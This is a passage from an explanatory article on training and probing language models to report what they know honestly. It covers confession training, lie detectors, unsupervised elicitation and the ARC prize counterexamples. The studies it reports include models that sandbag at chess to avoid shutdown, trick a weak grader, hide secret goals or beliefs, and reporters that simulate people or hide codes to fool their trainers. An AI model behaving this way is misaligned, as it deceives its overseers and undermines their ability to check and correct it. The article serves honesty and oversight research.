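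Confessing also meant disobeying an instruction. When instructions from the developer and the user conflicted, the fine-tuned model followed the developer's 61% of the time, down from 72% before fine-tuning. Li and colleagues think this drop contributed to the confessions but probably wasn't the main cause. A cleaner test would use secrets that the model can reveal without disobeying an instruction.

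### Training works on lies the model would have told

Li and colleagues then removed parts of the training to see which ones mattered. In one version, the false answers still appeared in the conversations, but the model trained only on the admissions that followed. It then admitted far fewer secret goals on two tasks and revealed no details on any of them.

The likely reason is that GPT-4.1 was already honest about its answers to school questions. Before any training, it correctly said whether its previous answer was true 99% of the time, so examples of honest admissions had almost nothing to correct. Training it only to give false answers lowered that figure to 72% (guessing would score 50%). In the full method, the admissions had to counteract this new dishonesty. Adding an instruction to give a false answer, which made the mistakes more like ones the model would make itself, restored some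 of the lost effect.

An Anthropic researcher concluded from this result that training a model to be honest makes it more honest in other settings only if it would otherwise have been dishonest in the training examples. For instance, training a model to say that elephants are larger than mice won't make it more honest if it already says so.

Adding more checkable questions of the same kind helps only up to a point. A newly trained predictive model doesn't yet answer questions reliably, so early examples may change its behaviour a great deal. Once it answers these questions honestly, more of them give the training nothing to correct. To improve the model further, developers have to find or create checkable questions on which it still says something it doesn't believe.

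Li and colleagues also tested whether the admissions should match the truth or the model's beliefs. They chose very hard questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong in all ten attempts, giving the same wrong answer at least 70% of the time. One version of the training taught the model to call the correct answer true and its own usual answer false. These statements were accurate but contradicted what the model apparently believed, and most of its honesty about secret goals disappeared. When they reversed the labels, so that the model called its own wrong answers true, much of that honesty returned.

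Fine-tuning on verified answers could run into the same problem. If the model doesn't know an answer, a correct label trains it to say something it doesn't believe. A few such labels might do no harm, but many could teach it to report what the trainers think instead of what it thinks. Leaving out questions the model can't answer might help, though this could also remove some where it knows the answer but is hiding it.

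### Dishonesty that the training never mentions

In November 2025, Anthropic published a comparison of ways to make dishonest models more honest. The newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that the comparison covered 32 models with different forms of dishonesty. The best single method was fine-tuning on honest responses to prompts that encourage deception, using examples unrelated to the tests. This raised average honesty from 27% to 52%, and adding certain prompts raised it to 65%.

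Three of the five test settings used models that researchers had trained to lie about something specific. Honesty training made these models lie less about those subjects, even though it didn't cover them. Christiano hoped for this kind of transfer, but even with the best combination, about a third of responses were still dishonest.

Models that researchers train to lie may be unusual, because they learn one narrow lie in brief training. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) instead studies open-weight models whose developers trained them to censor politically sensitive topics. These models often give false answers or refuse to answer, but they occasionally answer correctly, so they must have at least some of the facts.

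The researchers wrote 90 questions and collected more than 1,500 facts that a full set of answers could include. They fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on honest answers and confessions about unrelated topics, then collected ten responses to each question. They counted a fact as recovered if the responses stated it correctly more often than they contradicted it. Fine-tuning raised the share of facts that the 8-billion-parameter model recovered from 26% to 73%. The fine-tuning data contained none of these facts, so the model already knew them. The 32-billion-parameter model also improved, but by less.

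However, some of the improvement may not be due to the honesty data, because fine-tuning on ordinary chat data also made the models more truthful, though by a smaller amount. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that any further training may partly undo the censorship, or that practice in following instructions may encourage honest answers. But fine-tuning on the same chat questions with answers written by another model, DeepSeek, made the models less honest. None of the methods the researchers tried eliminated false responses.

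These experiments are more realistic than ones that put a secret in the prompt, because the models learned through training both the facts and the habit of hiding them. But the researchers could check the suppressed facts, and the models only had to state things that people had already written publicly.

### Rewarding confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early attempt to train models to report when they break instructions or take unintended shortcuts. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, OpenAI trained GPT-5 on ordinary tasks with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. But 25% of the time, the training applied to a report the model wrote after the task on whether it had complied with OpenAI's policies. Another model graded these reports for accuracy.

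A model may learn to produce answers that look better than they are because such answers earn rewards. Developers can ask the model for a separate report and reward that report only for its accuracy, so the model has less to gain by repeating the deception in the report.

After this training, GPT-5 confessed somewhat more reliably in tests that were unlike its training tasks. The Anthropic researcher who proposed the condition on honesty training doubted that GPT-5 had become more honest. It had already confessed fairly well before the training, and nothing in the training tasks clearly encouraged false confessions. OpenAI's researchers looked for cases where the model deliberately left a violation out of its confession, and found none before or after the training. The training may therefore have made the confessions more thorough, or made GPT-5 better at noticing violations.

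The OpenAI researchers agreed that they hadn't chosen the tests to encourage false confessions, and that blatant lies in confessions were already rare. But they didn't rule out a gain in honesty. They pointed out that the tests used different grading instructions from the training, and covered one specific violation at a time. One of them thought this made it unlikely that the model had only learned what the training grader rewarded, but accepted that a related problem was possible. The training grader seemed to give higher scores to longer confessions, which might also score better in the tests because they mention more possible faults. That would also produce more false confessions, and the researchers did see a slight rise in these on some tests.

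They also described an experiment in which the model began giving dishonest answers without being deliberately trained to lie. It had to write lines with a certain number of words, and it learned to trick a weak grader into accepting the wrong number. As it got better at this, it also became more likely to confess, until it admitted nearly every case. The OpenAI researchers hadn't repeated the experiment without confession training, so it is unclear how much the training helped. They expected confessions would have been less accurate without it, while the Anthropic researcher thought the confessions might have improved anyway.

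*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes follow-up results and a preliminary comparison with monitoring the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Developers can ask for confessions on any training task, without designing situations in which the model is likely to lie. This makes it practical to train on far more confessions and see whether the effect grows.

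Other attempts to separate reporting from ordinary answers have had mixed results. In Anthropic's comparison, training an alternative "honest persona" did worse than simpler fine-tuning and prompting. But *Split Personality Training* reports up to 96% accuracy with a second persona that reviews the main model's output. The researchers tested it on a model trained to exploit flaws in its reward and hide this. The persona also detected kinds of misbehaviour that its own training hadn't covered. In April 2026, Anthropic introduced "introspection adapters", which train a model to report behaviours it learned in fine-tuning and work even on models fine-tuned in very different ways.

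### Training a model to recognise its own lies

A model could instead learn to judge whether it has lied. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. Earlier lie detectors had often failed on new kinds of lie, possibly because they were trained on text unlike the lies that models themselves tell. The researchers therefore collected about 200,000 labelled responses from eight families of open-weight models, in 12 settings that encouraged lying.

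Some settings repeated the MASK procedure, and others encouraged models to agree with a user's mistaken opinion. In a chess setting, a model read that its developers would shut it down and delete it if it played too well. It then deliberately chose a weaker move, which is called sandbagging, and defended the move as its best.

In another setting, a model gave false explanations for its answers. The researchers showed it example questions with a star beside the correct answer, then gave it a question with a star beside a wrong answer. The model sometimes chose the starred answer and justified it with facts about the subject, without mentioning the star.

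The researchers labeled each response by comparing it with what the model said without pressure. GPT-5 then reviewed the candidates with access to the correct answers, and about 25% of the labels changed. The researchers still found the final labels hard to trust.

Researchers fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 models to read a conversation and answer the question "Did you lie?" with a single letter for yes or no. They trained each detector on half of the kinds of lie and tested it on the other half.

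| Model and test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 before fine-tuning, on the kinds of lie used in training | 0.60 |
| Gemma 3 after fine-tuning, on the same kinds | 0.95 |
| Gemma 3 after fine-tuning, on kinds left out of training | 0.70–0.75 |
| Gemma 3 27B without fine-tuning, depending on the lie and the prompt | 0.46–0.80 |
| Qwen3-235B without fine-tuning | 0.98–0.99 |

With 0.60 as the baseline and 0.95 as the ceiling, fine-tuning recovered 29–43% of the gap. That probably overstates the transfer, because Hopkins and colleagues report that fine-tuning barely beat prompting on the kinds of lie left out of training. Most of the improvement came in the first 400 examples. Neither more training nor combining more kinds of lie closed the gap.

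The fine-tuned detectors seemed to learn the surface features of each kind of lie. Training on one false claim of inability helped detect sandbagging at chess, which also involves pretending to lack an ability, but detectors trained on the other kinds of lie were almost useless there. Training on one form of agreement with users helped with similar forms. Training on factual lies didn't help with lies told in a role.

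Qwen3-235B has almost nine times as many parameters as the largest Gemma model tested, so its much better scores don't show that asking a model is better than fine-tuning it. The researchers also tried fine-tuning larger models such as Qwen, but the results were inconclusive, partly because there was so little room for improvement. Smaller models performed near chance when merely asked. Recognising these lies therefore seems to depend heavily on a model's general capability, which this fine-tuning didn't increase.

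Models of every size also did better when the researchers asked whether "the AI" in a transcript had lied than when they asked "Did you lie?" Models sometimes stick to a lie when asked about it in the same conversation, perhaps because they are still playing a role. But a model reading a transcript is judging it as an outsider, so a high score doesn't show that it can report on its own reasons.

### Three explanations for the failure

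Hopkins and colleagues' first explanation is that a model may have no access to the reason for its answer. In the experiment with stars, one process may choose an answer based on the star, while another writes an explanation based only on the question. If so, the second process makes up a plausible reason without concealing anything. Labelling the explanation a lie won't teach the model to report the real reason, however many labels are used, because the model can't find out what that reason is.

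The better results from outside judges fit this explanation, but the researchers didn't examine the networks to test it. Atkinson and colleagues' experiments on preferences suggest a possible mechanism, since information that enters a network in its late layers can affect a choice without the network being able to report it.

Another possibility is that some of the labelled lies were reflexes. Smith and Chughtai (2025) argue that misleading behaviour doesn't always involve a plan to mislead. A stick insect, for example, misleads predators without intending to. Similarly, an unsure model may change its answer because a user worded the question differently. In one of the settings about agreement, 46% of the labels changed when GPT-5 reviewed them. A detector trained on such labels may learn to recognise agreement instead of dishonesty.

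The pressure may also change what the model believes. In an example from Hopkins and colleagues, a model playing a drug company spokesperson blames a recall on packaging when the real concern was contamination. While it plays the role, the model may represent the packaging story as true. Its answer would then contradict what it says in a neutral setting but not what it believes at the time, and a detector might learn only to detect the change in context.

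Better labels would help with reflexes and changes of belief, but not with reasons the model can't access. But bad labels are unlikely to explain the whole failure. Qwen's near-perfect scores suggest that a capable model can match the labels without training on them, so the labels must follow a fairly general pattern. Gemma may have missed this pattern because it could get high training scores by learning a separate cue for each kind of lie.

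Hopkins and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters and asked for a one-letter answer without reasoning. Training the whole network or letting the model reason first might work better. They also didn't test lies that arise in real use.

### Does the model believe something else?

Training a model to lie creates another difficulty for lie detection. Researchers who fine-tune a model to say that the sky is green can't assume it still believes the sky is blue. It may now believe the sky is green, or it may have learned to give the answer automatically without representing it as false.

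*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) examined seven families of open-weight models that researchers had trained to have hidden behaviours, and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. A method's failure to detect such "lies" may therefore be weak evidence about how well it detects real ones, and its successes may come from detecting something else.

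The researchers built 13 models for which there was better evidence of hidden beliefs. One acted on the belief that the user was female. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it used the feminine form *allée*, but when asked directly, it denied having any information about the user's gender. Its written reasoning showed that it used the belief to translate and deliberately hid it when asked. On new tasks that depended on the user's gender but didn't ask about it, the versions based on the newer of two Qwen models used the trained belief 78% of the time.

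Cooney and colleagues tested four lie detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on lies and accuracy on honest answers, on which guessing scores 0.50. The three detectors that used probes or the model's output probabilities had median scores of 0.81–0.85 when a prompt told the model to lie, but only 0.50–0.65 on the trained models. The best of the three read the model's activations while it answered a question about whether it had lied.

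A fourth detector, which had another model read the written reasoning, scored 0.82. The comparison favours this detector because the researchers kept only examples whose reasoning revealed the belief. This bias is hard to avoid. To prove that a model believes something other than what it says, researchers already need a way to detect the lie, so the test would exclude any model that concealed its belief perfectly.

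Qwen3-235B's success at recognising lies told under pressure may therefore not carry over to models that learned during training to hide something. Casademunt and colleagues found that censored models could judge their own false statements almost as well as an uncensored model could. But those statements were about public facts, so a model could recognise them as false without knowing why it had made them. The models also did best when the researchers attributed the statement to another model. When asked about its own last response, the 8-billion-parameter model confessed more often after truthful responses than after untruthful ones.

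### What transfers and what doesn't

The experiments with large gains trained models to state something, while the one with poor transfer trained them to classify.

| Experiment | What the model practised | What was new in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Admitting false answers to school questions | Secret goals in long tasks | F1 rose from 0 to 0.98 |
| Anthropic's comparison | Answering honestly despite prompts to deceive | Other forms of dishonesty | Honesty rose from 27% to 52% |
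| Casademunt and colleagues | Honest answers and confessions on unrelated topics | Facts the model had learned to suppress | An 8-billion-parameter model's recovered facts rose from 26% to 73% |
| Hopkins and colleagues | Labelling responses as lies or truths | Other kinds of lie | AUROC of 0.70–0.75, compared with 0.95 on trained kinds |

A model that can already state a fact may only need to become more likely to state it. That change could apply equally to a mistake in a quiz and a secret about flights. Classifying lies requires a rule that separates them from honest answers. Making a model more likely to confess doesn't give it that rule, because it also makes more false confessions. In Anthropic's comparison, an honesty-trained model was only slightly better than the original at classifying statements, with an AUROC of 0.88 compared with 0.82.

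The tests also differ in how much they leave out of training. Li and colleagues' four tasks look very different from school questions, but in all of them the model can read the secret in its instructions. Hopkins and colleagues left out whole kinds of lie, including some that the model may not have been able to recognise as lies. None of these experiments made a fair comparison, which would train the same model on the same examples, once to give honest answers and once to classify dishonest ones, then test both versions on the same kinds of lie.

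Honesty training can't make a model report information it can't access when it answers. A model told to book American Airlines can reread the instruction, but one that followed a star may have no record that the star affected its choice. Plunkett and colleagues successfully trained models to report the weights behind their choices, which suggests that training can sometimes improve access too, at least when the answer takes a simple, familiar form.

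It is also unclear whether models have a single trait of honesty that training can strengthen. *Spilling the Beans* suggests something like one, since training models to admit mistakes about school subjects also led them to confess secret goals. By contrast, *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* reports that training a model on statements that contradict its latent knowledge made it only weakly more dishonest about unrelated things. Honesty may not spread easily from one subject to another either.

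All of these experiments depend on people knowing when a model has said something false. A commenter on *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* objects that people can't do this in the cases that matter most for eliciting latent knowledge. People who can't tell whether an answer is right also can't tell whether a confession that says "this is fine" is right. The commenter expects confession training to help while models are bad at predicting which false statements they can get away with, and to help much less once they are good at it. A human simulator would then report no problem in its confession for the same reason it reported none in its answer.

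## Adding training signals for questions nobody can check

Neither verified answers nor confessions can reliably separate a direct translator from a human simulator. Researchers have therefore looked for training signals that don't require knowing the right answer, such as whether an answer sounds reasonable or fits the model's other answers. Each signal rules out some bad reporters but not all of them.

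### Rewarding plausible answers

Christiano added a reward for answers about tone that are at least plausible, alongside training on verified answers about grammar and definitions. If a trainer who knows no French asks whether an author is angry or sad, and the model replies that "en colère" means "angry", the trainer can still penalise the reply for not answering the question.

In *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, Christiano guessed that this would make accurate reports about tone much more likely. The model would have to tell the truth about two subjects and at least sound right about the third, and telling the truth about all three might be the easiest rule to learn.

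But convincing inventions also pass, and a human simulator should be especially good at producing them. Christiano also suggested penalising a claimed tone that fits the literal meaning too poorly, but this could penalise an honest model, because an evaluator with a dictionary might reject the right answer about a sarcastic remark such as "Bravo, c'est du propre !"

### Checking answers against each other

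Inventing answers is harder for a model if they have to be consistent with each other. Christiano proposed asking the model about the same French construction in several contexts and comparing its descriptions.

Christiano and colleagues applied the idea to the vault. Suppose two runs have nearly identical actions and footage, but a viewer can see the tampering in only one of them. A human simulator reports tampering only in that run, which should make people suspicious. To avoid this, it would have to compare its answer on each run with its answers on others. If trainers choose the comparisons at random, it could have to consider so many that answering honestly takes less computation.

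The researchers' counterexample is a reporter that works out which answers will look consistent to people. They suspected that such answers always exist, because otherwise people could establish the truth from consistency alone. In practice, people also rely on assumptions such as "simple theories that have worked before will work again" to choose between consistent stories. Finding the answers might also take little computation, since it depends mostly on how people reason rather than on how complicated the predictive model is. But the researchers considered this argument far from conclusive, and thought some consistency check might still give the translator a large advantage.

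### Penalising how the reporter works

Trainers can also look at how a reporter computes its answers. Training would then minimise a sum:

total loss = loss on the questions + penalty on the reporter

If all the labels are correct, a reporter that translates what the model knows and one that simulates a person have the same loss on the questions, so the penalty determines which has the lower total loss. Penalties on complexity and computing time can fail when translating is harder than simulating a person. Christiano and colleagues also considered two penalties based on how the reporter uses the predictive model.

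One signal penalizes the reporter according to how much computation the model must do to produce what the reporter reads. A translator can read something the model computes early, such as the variables for the diamond, while a simulator needs the predicted footage, which the model computes last. Suppose a robber steals the diamond behind a fake screen that rips much later. The translator can answer as soon as the model has computed the theft, but the simulator has to wait until the model has computed the rip, which determines whether a viewer will find out.

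This penalty fails if the robber is more careful. He first alters the camera so that it will always show a diamond, and he steals the diamond only if nobody can notice. When he alters the camera, the model may not yet have computed whether he will steal the diamond, but it can already predict that viewers will think it is safe. A bad reporter could answer "safe" as soon as it finds either that the diamond will stay or that viewers will think it will. It would finish before the translator and get a smaller penalty.

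The other penalty applies to reporters that would work with many different predictive models. A translator depends on details of one model, such as which variables represent the diamond, while a simulator only needs to find the footage and so would work with any model that stores footage in the same way. But a simulator could avoid the penalty by checking whether it is attached to the expected model and giving nonsense answers if it isn't. This check is simple if the model has a short description, as a simulation of many atoms obeying a few physical laws might.

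### Proposals from a prize contest

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for better training methods. It received 197 proposals and gave out $274,000 in awards, including 32 prizes for proposals that overcame every counterexample it had already listed. It then described new counterexamples to those proposals.

Some entrants suggested rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictive model's internal state. A simulator should score badly because it gives the same answer for any two worlds with the same footage. But a reporter can use the model's state as a random seed, an arbitrary number that determines a random choice. If a person who saw the footage would think there was a 20% chance of theft, the reporter could use the seed to pick a world that fits the footage, so that it says "stolen" in about 20% of such cases. Its answers would be varied and plausible,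 but they would have no connection to whether anyone took the diamond.

A common improvement was to require the answers to help another AI with a task, such as guessing the predictive model's activations. Random answers would make that task difficult. But a reporter could hide a code in its choice of words, and if trainers removed differences in wording, it could hide the code in details that the footage doesn't determine. The center considered it a substantial extra assumption that a reporter would use those details, so proposals that failed only in this way still won prizes.

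Other proposals had similar gaps.

| Proposal | Why a simulator might fail | How a bad reporter could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Require answers to change smoothly as the world changes | If a thief raises a fake screen faster each time, the simulator's answer jumps from "stolen" to "safe" once the camera misses the movement | If the model stores facts as sentences, adding "not" is a small change to its state, so the translator's answers jump too |
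| Compress the model's state until nobody can reconstruct the footage | The simulator needs the footage | The compression step simulates the person and passes on only that person's beliefs |
| Penalise reporters that another AI could adapt to predict people | The simulator contains a model of human reasoning | A simulator can scramble its computation so that adapting it is too hard |
| Edit the model's state to change one answer, then check that the other answers change sensibly | The translator's answers depend on what the model uses to predict | The reporter treats the edit as a coded message and describes what a person would expect in that case |

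One proposal, which resembles a common argument for optimism, is to start with a simple predictive model, for which honest translation may be the easiest rule, and improve the model gradually. At each step, the reporter would need only a small update to stay honest but a larger one to become a simulator. The center objected that a model may acquire an entirely new way of predicting, as when it switches from tracking cells in the Game of Life to tracking whole objects. The reporter would then need a new translator for that part of the model, and adding a simulator may be easier, which could leave the reporter honest about some things and not others.

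Most of these counterexamples assume that simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating the model's knowledge into answers, and some involve reporters so contrived that SGD may never find them.

### Contrast-consistent search

Some methods use consistency without any correct answers at all, which researchers call unsupervised elicitation. An influential early example is contrast-consistent search (CCS), from Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. It trains a linear probe as follows:

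1. Write each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No".
2. Record the model's activations for both versions.
3. Subtract the average activations for all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No". Otherwise the probe could simply detect the last word.
4. Train the probe to give each version a probability of being true, *p*⁺ for "Yes" and *p*⁻ for "No", while minimising the loss below.

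loss = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + [min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and 0.9 and 0.9 give 1.45.

CCS had an average accuracy of 71.2% across five models and ten sets of questions. The models' own answers averaged 67.2% and a probe trained on correct labels averaged 83.7%, so CCS closed about a quarter of the gap between them. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions in the prompt of a model called UnifiedQA, the model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of CCS didn't fall. One weakness of CCS is that its loss doesn't determine which side of the probe means "true". For their evaluation, Burns and colleagues used whichever choice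 was more accurate.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss doesn't single out knowledge. A probe can track any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, by setting *p*⁺ = 1 and *p*⁻ = 0 when the question has the property and the reverse when it doesn't. The probabilities then add up to one and one of them is zero, so the loss is zero, the same as for a probe that tracks the truth.

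The proof shows that such probes can exist but doesn't show that training will find them. In the researchers' experiments, probes tended to learn whichever feature was most prominent in the activations. The researchers asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, whether film reviews were positive and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of the CCS probes identified the added word perfectly.

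Probes also learned to predict a character's opinion instead of a film review's sentiment when the prompt stated what the character, Alice, thought of the review. In another test, the prompt explained that Alice always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. The CCS probes differed only in their random starting points, but almost half of them gave Alice's wrong answers for companies and the right answers for other topics. Farquhar and colleagues note that, instead of tracking Alice's opinion, the probes in the film test might have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matched the one at the end of the prompt.

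The researchers expected stricter consistency tests to rule out "Banana" but not Alice. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text. Each set of beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own knowledge, and so can the beliefs of the person a human simulator imitates.

### Internal coherence maximization

A stricter test is whether a whole set of labels looks like one concept to the model. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, turned this into a method called internal coherence maximization (ICM). It searches for a set of labels *D* with a high score:

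*U*(*D*) = α × *P*(*D*) − *I*(*D*)

*P*(*D*) = Σ log *P*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, all the other labelled examples)

Here *y*ᵢ is the label for example *x*ᵢ, and *P*(*D*) measures how easily the model can predict each label from the rest. *I*(*D*) counts contradictions, and α sets the balance between the two. The formula includes *I*(*D*) because labeling every example "true" would also make the labels easy to predict.

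Wen and colleagues give an example with four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of each. Exactly one claim in each opposing pair must be true. Calling honesty and correct code more harmless fits what the model has learned about harmlessness, so the model can predict each of those labels well from the others, and they score highly.

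Trying every set of labels would take too long, so ICM starts with about eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and sometimes keeps ones that lower it, though less often as the search continues. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the resulting labels.

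| Task | Best CCS probe | Fine-tuned on ICM labels | Fine-tuned on people's or correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to school maths problems | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Judging answers to questions that invite misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (labels from individual people) |

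In another test, the model had to guess which of two blog posts a man had written. People were right 60% of the time, while ICM reached about 80%, as good as prompting with correct labels. A model that simulated those people would have scored about 60%, so ICM can elicit an ability that the people checking the answers lack. The researchers also used ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with human labels, though it did worse on maths and code.

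ICM can only find concepts that already come naturally to the model. Wen and colleagues showed this with a made-up preference for poems that mention the sun. The model had no information about this preference, and ICM did no better than guessing. That failure is harmless, but the same limitation matters if a popular mistake comes more naturally to the model than the truth.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) treats ICM, debate between models and similar methods as ways of finding the behaviour that is most probable as a whole under a pretrained model. This is also the simplest behaviour, in the sense that it has the shortest description under that model's assumptions. The paper argues that a pretrained model is the best available source of such assumptions because it learned from the most data. But people wrote much of that data, so a simulator of common beliefs could also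 have a short description.

*Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that much simpler methods do almost as well on the same tasks. Prompts containing examples with random labels recovered 53–93% of the accuracy gap between no examples and many correct ones. A method that fed the model's own predictions back as examples, and removed contradictions between them, recovered 83–100%. The model therefore needs little more than a reminder of what the question is to do well on these tasks. With about 30,000 training examples instead of 2,000, correct labels raised accuracy by around ten more points, while the unsupervised methods mostly didn't improve. The larger set of correct labels probably taught the model something new.

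Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM with the original code and settings. On the task of choosing replies, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. Without correct answers, nobody would know when to stop. They also found that the rule against contradictions on TruthfulQA used the correct labels. For instance, it required four wrong answers about Europe's largest non-capital city to get the same label. If the model recognised one as false, it automatically got the others right. The 90.9% therefore probably overstates what the method can do without labels.

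### Predicting one model's answer from another's

Consistency between different models can provide a signal too. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a technique called peer prediction, which economists and others developed to reward honest answers when nobody can check them. A small model estimates how likely model B is to give a certain answer, then reads model A's answer and estimates again. Model A's reward is:

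log *P*(B's answer | A's answer) − log *P*(B's answer)

If the estimate rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the reward is about 0.92. If it falls to 0.1, the reward is about −0.69. An honest, informative answer describes the world, so it should help predict what others will say about the world.

In one experiment, malicious fine-tuning had made an 8-billion-parameter model less truthful. Training it with this reward restored most of the lost truthfulness, although the small model had only 0.135 billion parameters. Small models did much worse as direct judges. They did worse than random guessing when judging deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size.

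Qiu and colleagues also prove that if all the models share the same prior beliefs, none of them gains by being the only one to stop answering honestly, and no other stable arrangement gives them a higher reward. A large and varied group of models can make up for differences in those beliefs. But the proof assumes that a model can report only its own answer or an altered version of it. It doesn't cover models that all report something else they know, such as human simulators, which report what a person would say and would be very good at predicting one another.

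### Stress tests

Canavan and colleagues included many of these methods in their tests with distractions. They used Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, without any assistant training. They compared prompts, probes trained without labels, a probe trained on easy labelled examples (statements about which of two numbers is larger), and combinations of these.

A character's agreement with one of two maths solutions lowered most methods' accuracy by over ten percentage points. Other distractions had smaller effects. Extra punctuation in one of the solutions usually changed accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. The researchers suggest that the character's opinion is more prominent to the model. In 2024, *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* proposed a remedy that groups similar examples and adjusts each group's activations separately,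 but it made no appreciable difference against the character's opinion.

When the prompt asked whether political statements were factually accurate, only some combinations of probes avoided tracking the statements' political leaning. When it asked whether comments from news sites were sexually explicit, most methods tracked toxicity at least as well as sexual explicitness.

The best result came from a test on shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. Methods had to tell ordinary sequences of ten commands from sequences that downloaded and ran a harmless stand-in for malware. In practice, nearly all the available examples would be safe, so the researchers also trained the unsupervised methods on sets that were 99% or 100% safe. The probe trained only on number comparisons didn't use these unbalanced sets, so it reached an AUROC of 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model.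 None of the other methods scored above 0.75 in this setting.

This is an impressive jump from the easy questions to the hard ones, but it didn't work with the smaller model, where the same probe reached only 0.67. A method might also have gained some accuracy by recognising a weaker AI's commands, which appeared in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones.

Every method was also overconfident about political value judgements, which have no correct answer. To measure this, the researchers calculated how much of the variation in a method's scores came from the maths solutions mixed in with the judgements. A good method would get close to 100%, because it would give confident scores to the maths and neutral ones to the judgements. A method that treated both alike would get 50%. No method that worked without labels for the hard questions reached 60%, even though some of them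 judged the maths well.

Canavan and colleagues hoped that easy labelled questions could exclude irrelevant concepts while unsupervised training found the ones that mattered on hard questions. They trained probes on both signals at once, and also combined 128 or 256 probes in the hope that some would track the truth. Both approaches sometimes helped, but neither was reliable. They didn't test fine-tuning the whole model, which might behave differently. But the unsupervised probes had help they wouldn't get in real use, because the researchers used correct answers to decide which direction meant "true".

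### Describing the evaluator to the model

Another kind of signal indicates how reliable the model's feedback is. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) attach a description of the evaluator to each training example. After training, they describe a better evaluator than any the model has seen and hope the model will answer to that evaluator's standard.

In their main test of honesty, a user adds two one-digit numbers and asks a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model whether the answer is correct. The evaluator has a suggestibility *s*, and the model's reward is:

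| User's answer | Model says "correct" | Model says "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 or *s*, whichever is larger | 0 |
| Wrong | *s* | 1 |

During training, *s* varied from 0.5 to 1.5, and the prompt stated it as a percentage from 33% to 100%. The researchers then tested the model with a stated suggestibility of 0%. Models trained with the description agreed with 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for models trained without it. Overall accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. Descriptions that didn't match the actual rewards gave no benefit, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the improvement.

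The runs behind this average differed greatly. Six of the nine learned to respond strongly to the description, while the other three remained about as agreeable as the original model, which had accepted 47.4% of wrong answers. The researchers also chose which saved copy of a model to use by testing the copies at 17%, a level they had left out of training. Developers couldn't do this for questions whose answers they don't know.

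The test is also easier than it may look. In about half of the training examples, *s* was below 1, so rejecting a wrong answer earned more reward than accepting it. The model was therefore often rewarded for honesty when the stated suggestibility was below 67%, and it only had to continue that pattern down to 0%. Without the description, accepting and rejecting wrong answers earned about the same reward on average, so training gave the other models little incentive to improve.

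In a second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a Llama model on political writing with either a progressive or a conservative slant, then asked it for an unbiased perspective. Describing the slant during training raised the share of even-handed responses from 49.8% to 64.8%. But the model scored 82.0% before this fine-tuning, so the descriptions only reduced the damage from the biased examples.

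Entrants in the Alignment Research Center's contest had suggested something similar in 2022. They proposed numbering evaluators in order of how careful they were, training a model on their judgements, and then asking it for the judgement of an evaluator with a much higher number. The center objected that the model would probably learn how the data for each number was produced. It could then behave badly when given a number that no real evaluator had, or treat that number as a mistake.

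In response to this objection, Harris and colleagues say they expect a model to pay some attention to descriptions of imaginary evaluators, because descriptions of real ones were useful in training, but they are uncertain. They also concede that the descriptions will be imperfect, though they think describing how people gave feedback is easier than giving perfect feedback.

In their arithmetic test, an evaluator who can't be swayed is easy to describe, and the model can do the sums itself. In the vault, trainers would have to describe an evaluator who never misses a theft. The model might then report everything it knows, or it might answer as the best human investigator would and say the diamond is safe when the thief has used a trick no person could detect.

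## What the gap between using and reporting means for oversight

An overseer often has to approve an AI system's plan before seeing the result, with only some measurements and the system's own account to go on. The gap between using knowledge and reporting it could make that account least helpful when the overseer most needs it. The argument runs as follows:

1. The system acts on knowledge that its overseers lack.
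2. The overseers judge its actions by what they can observe and by what it tells them.
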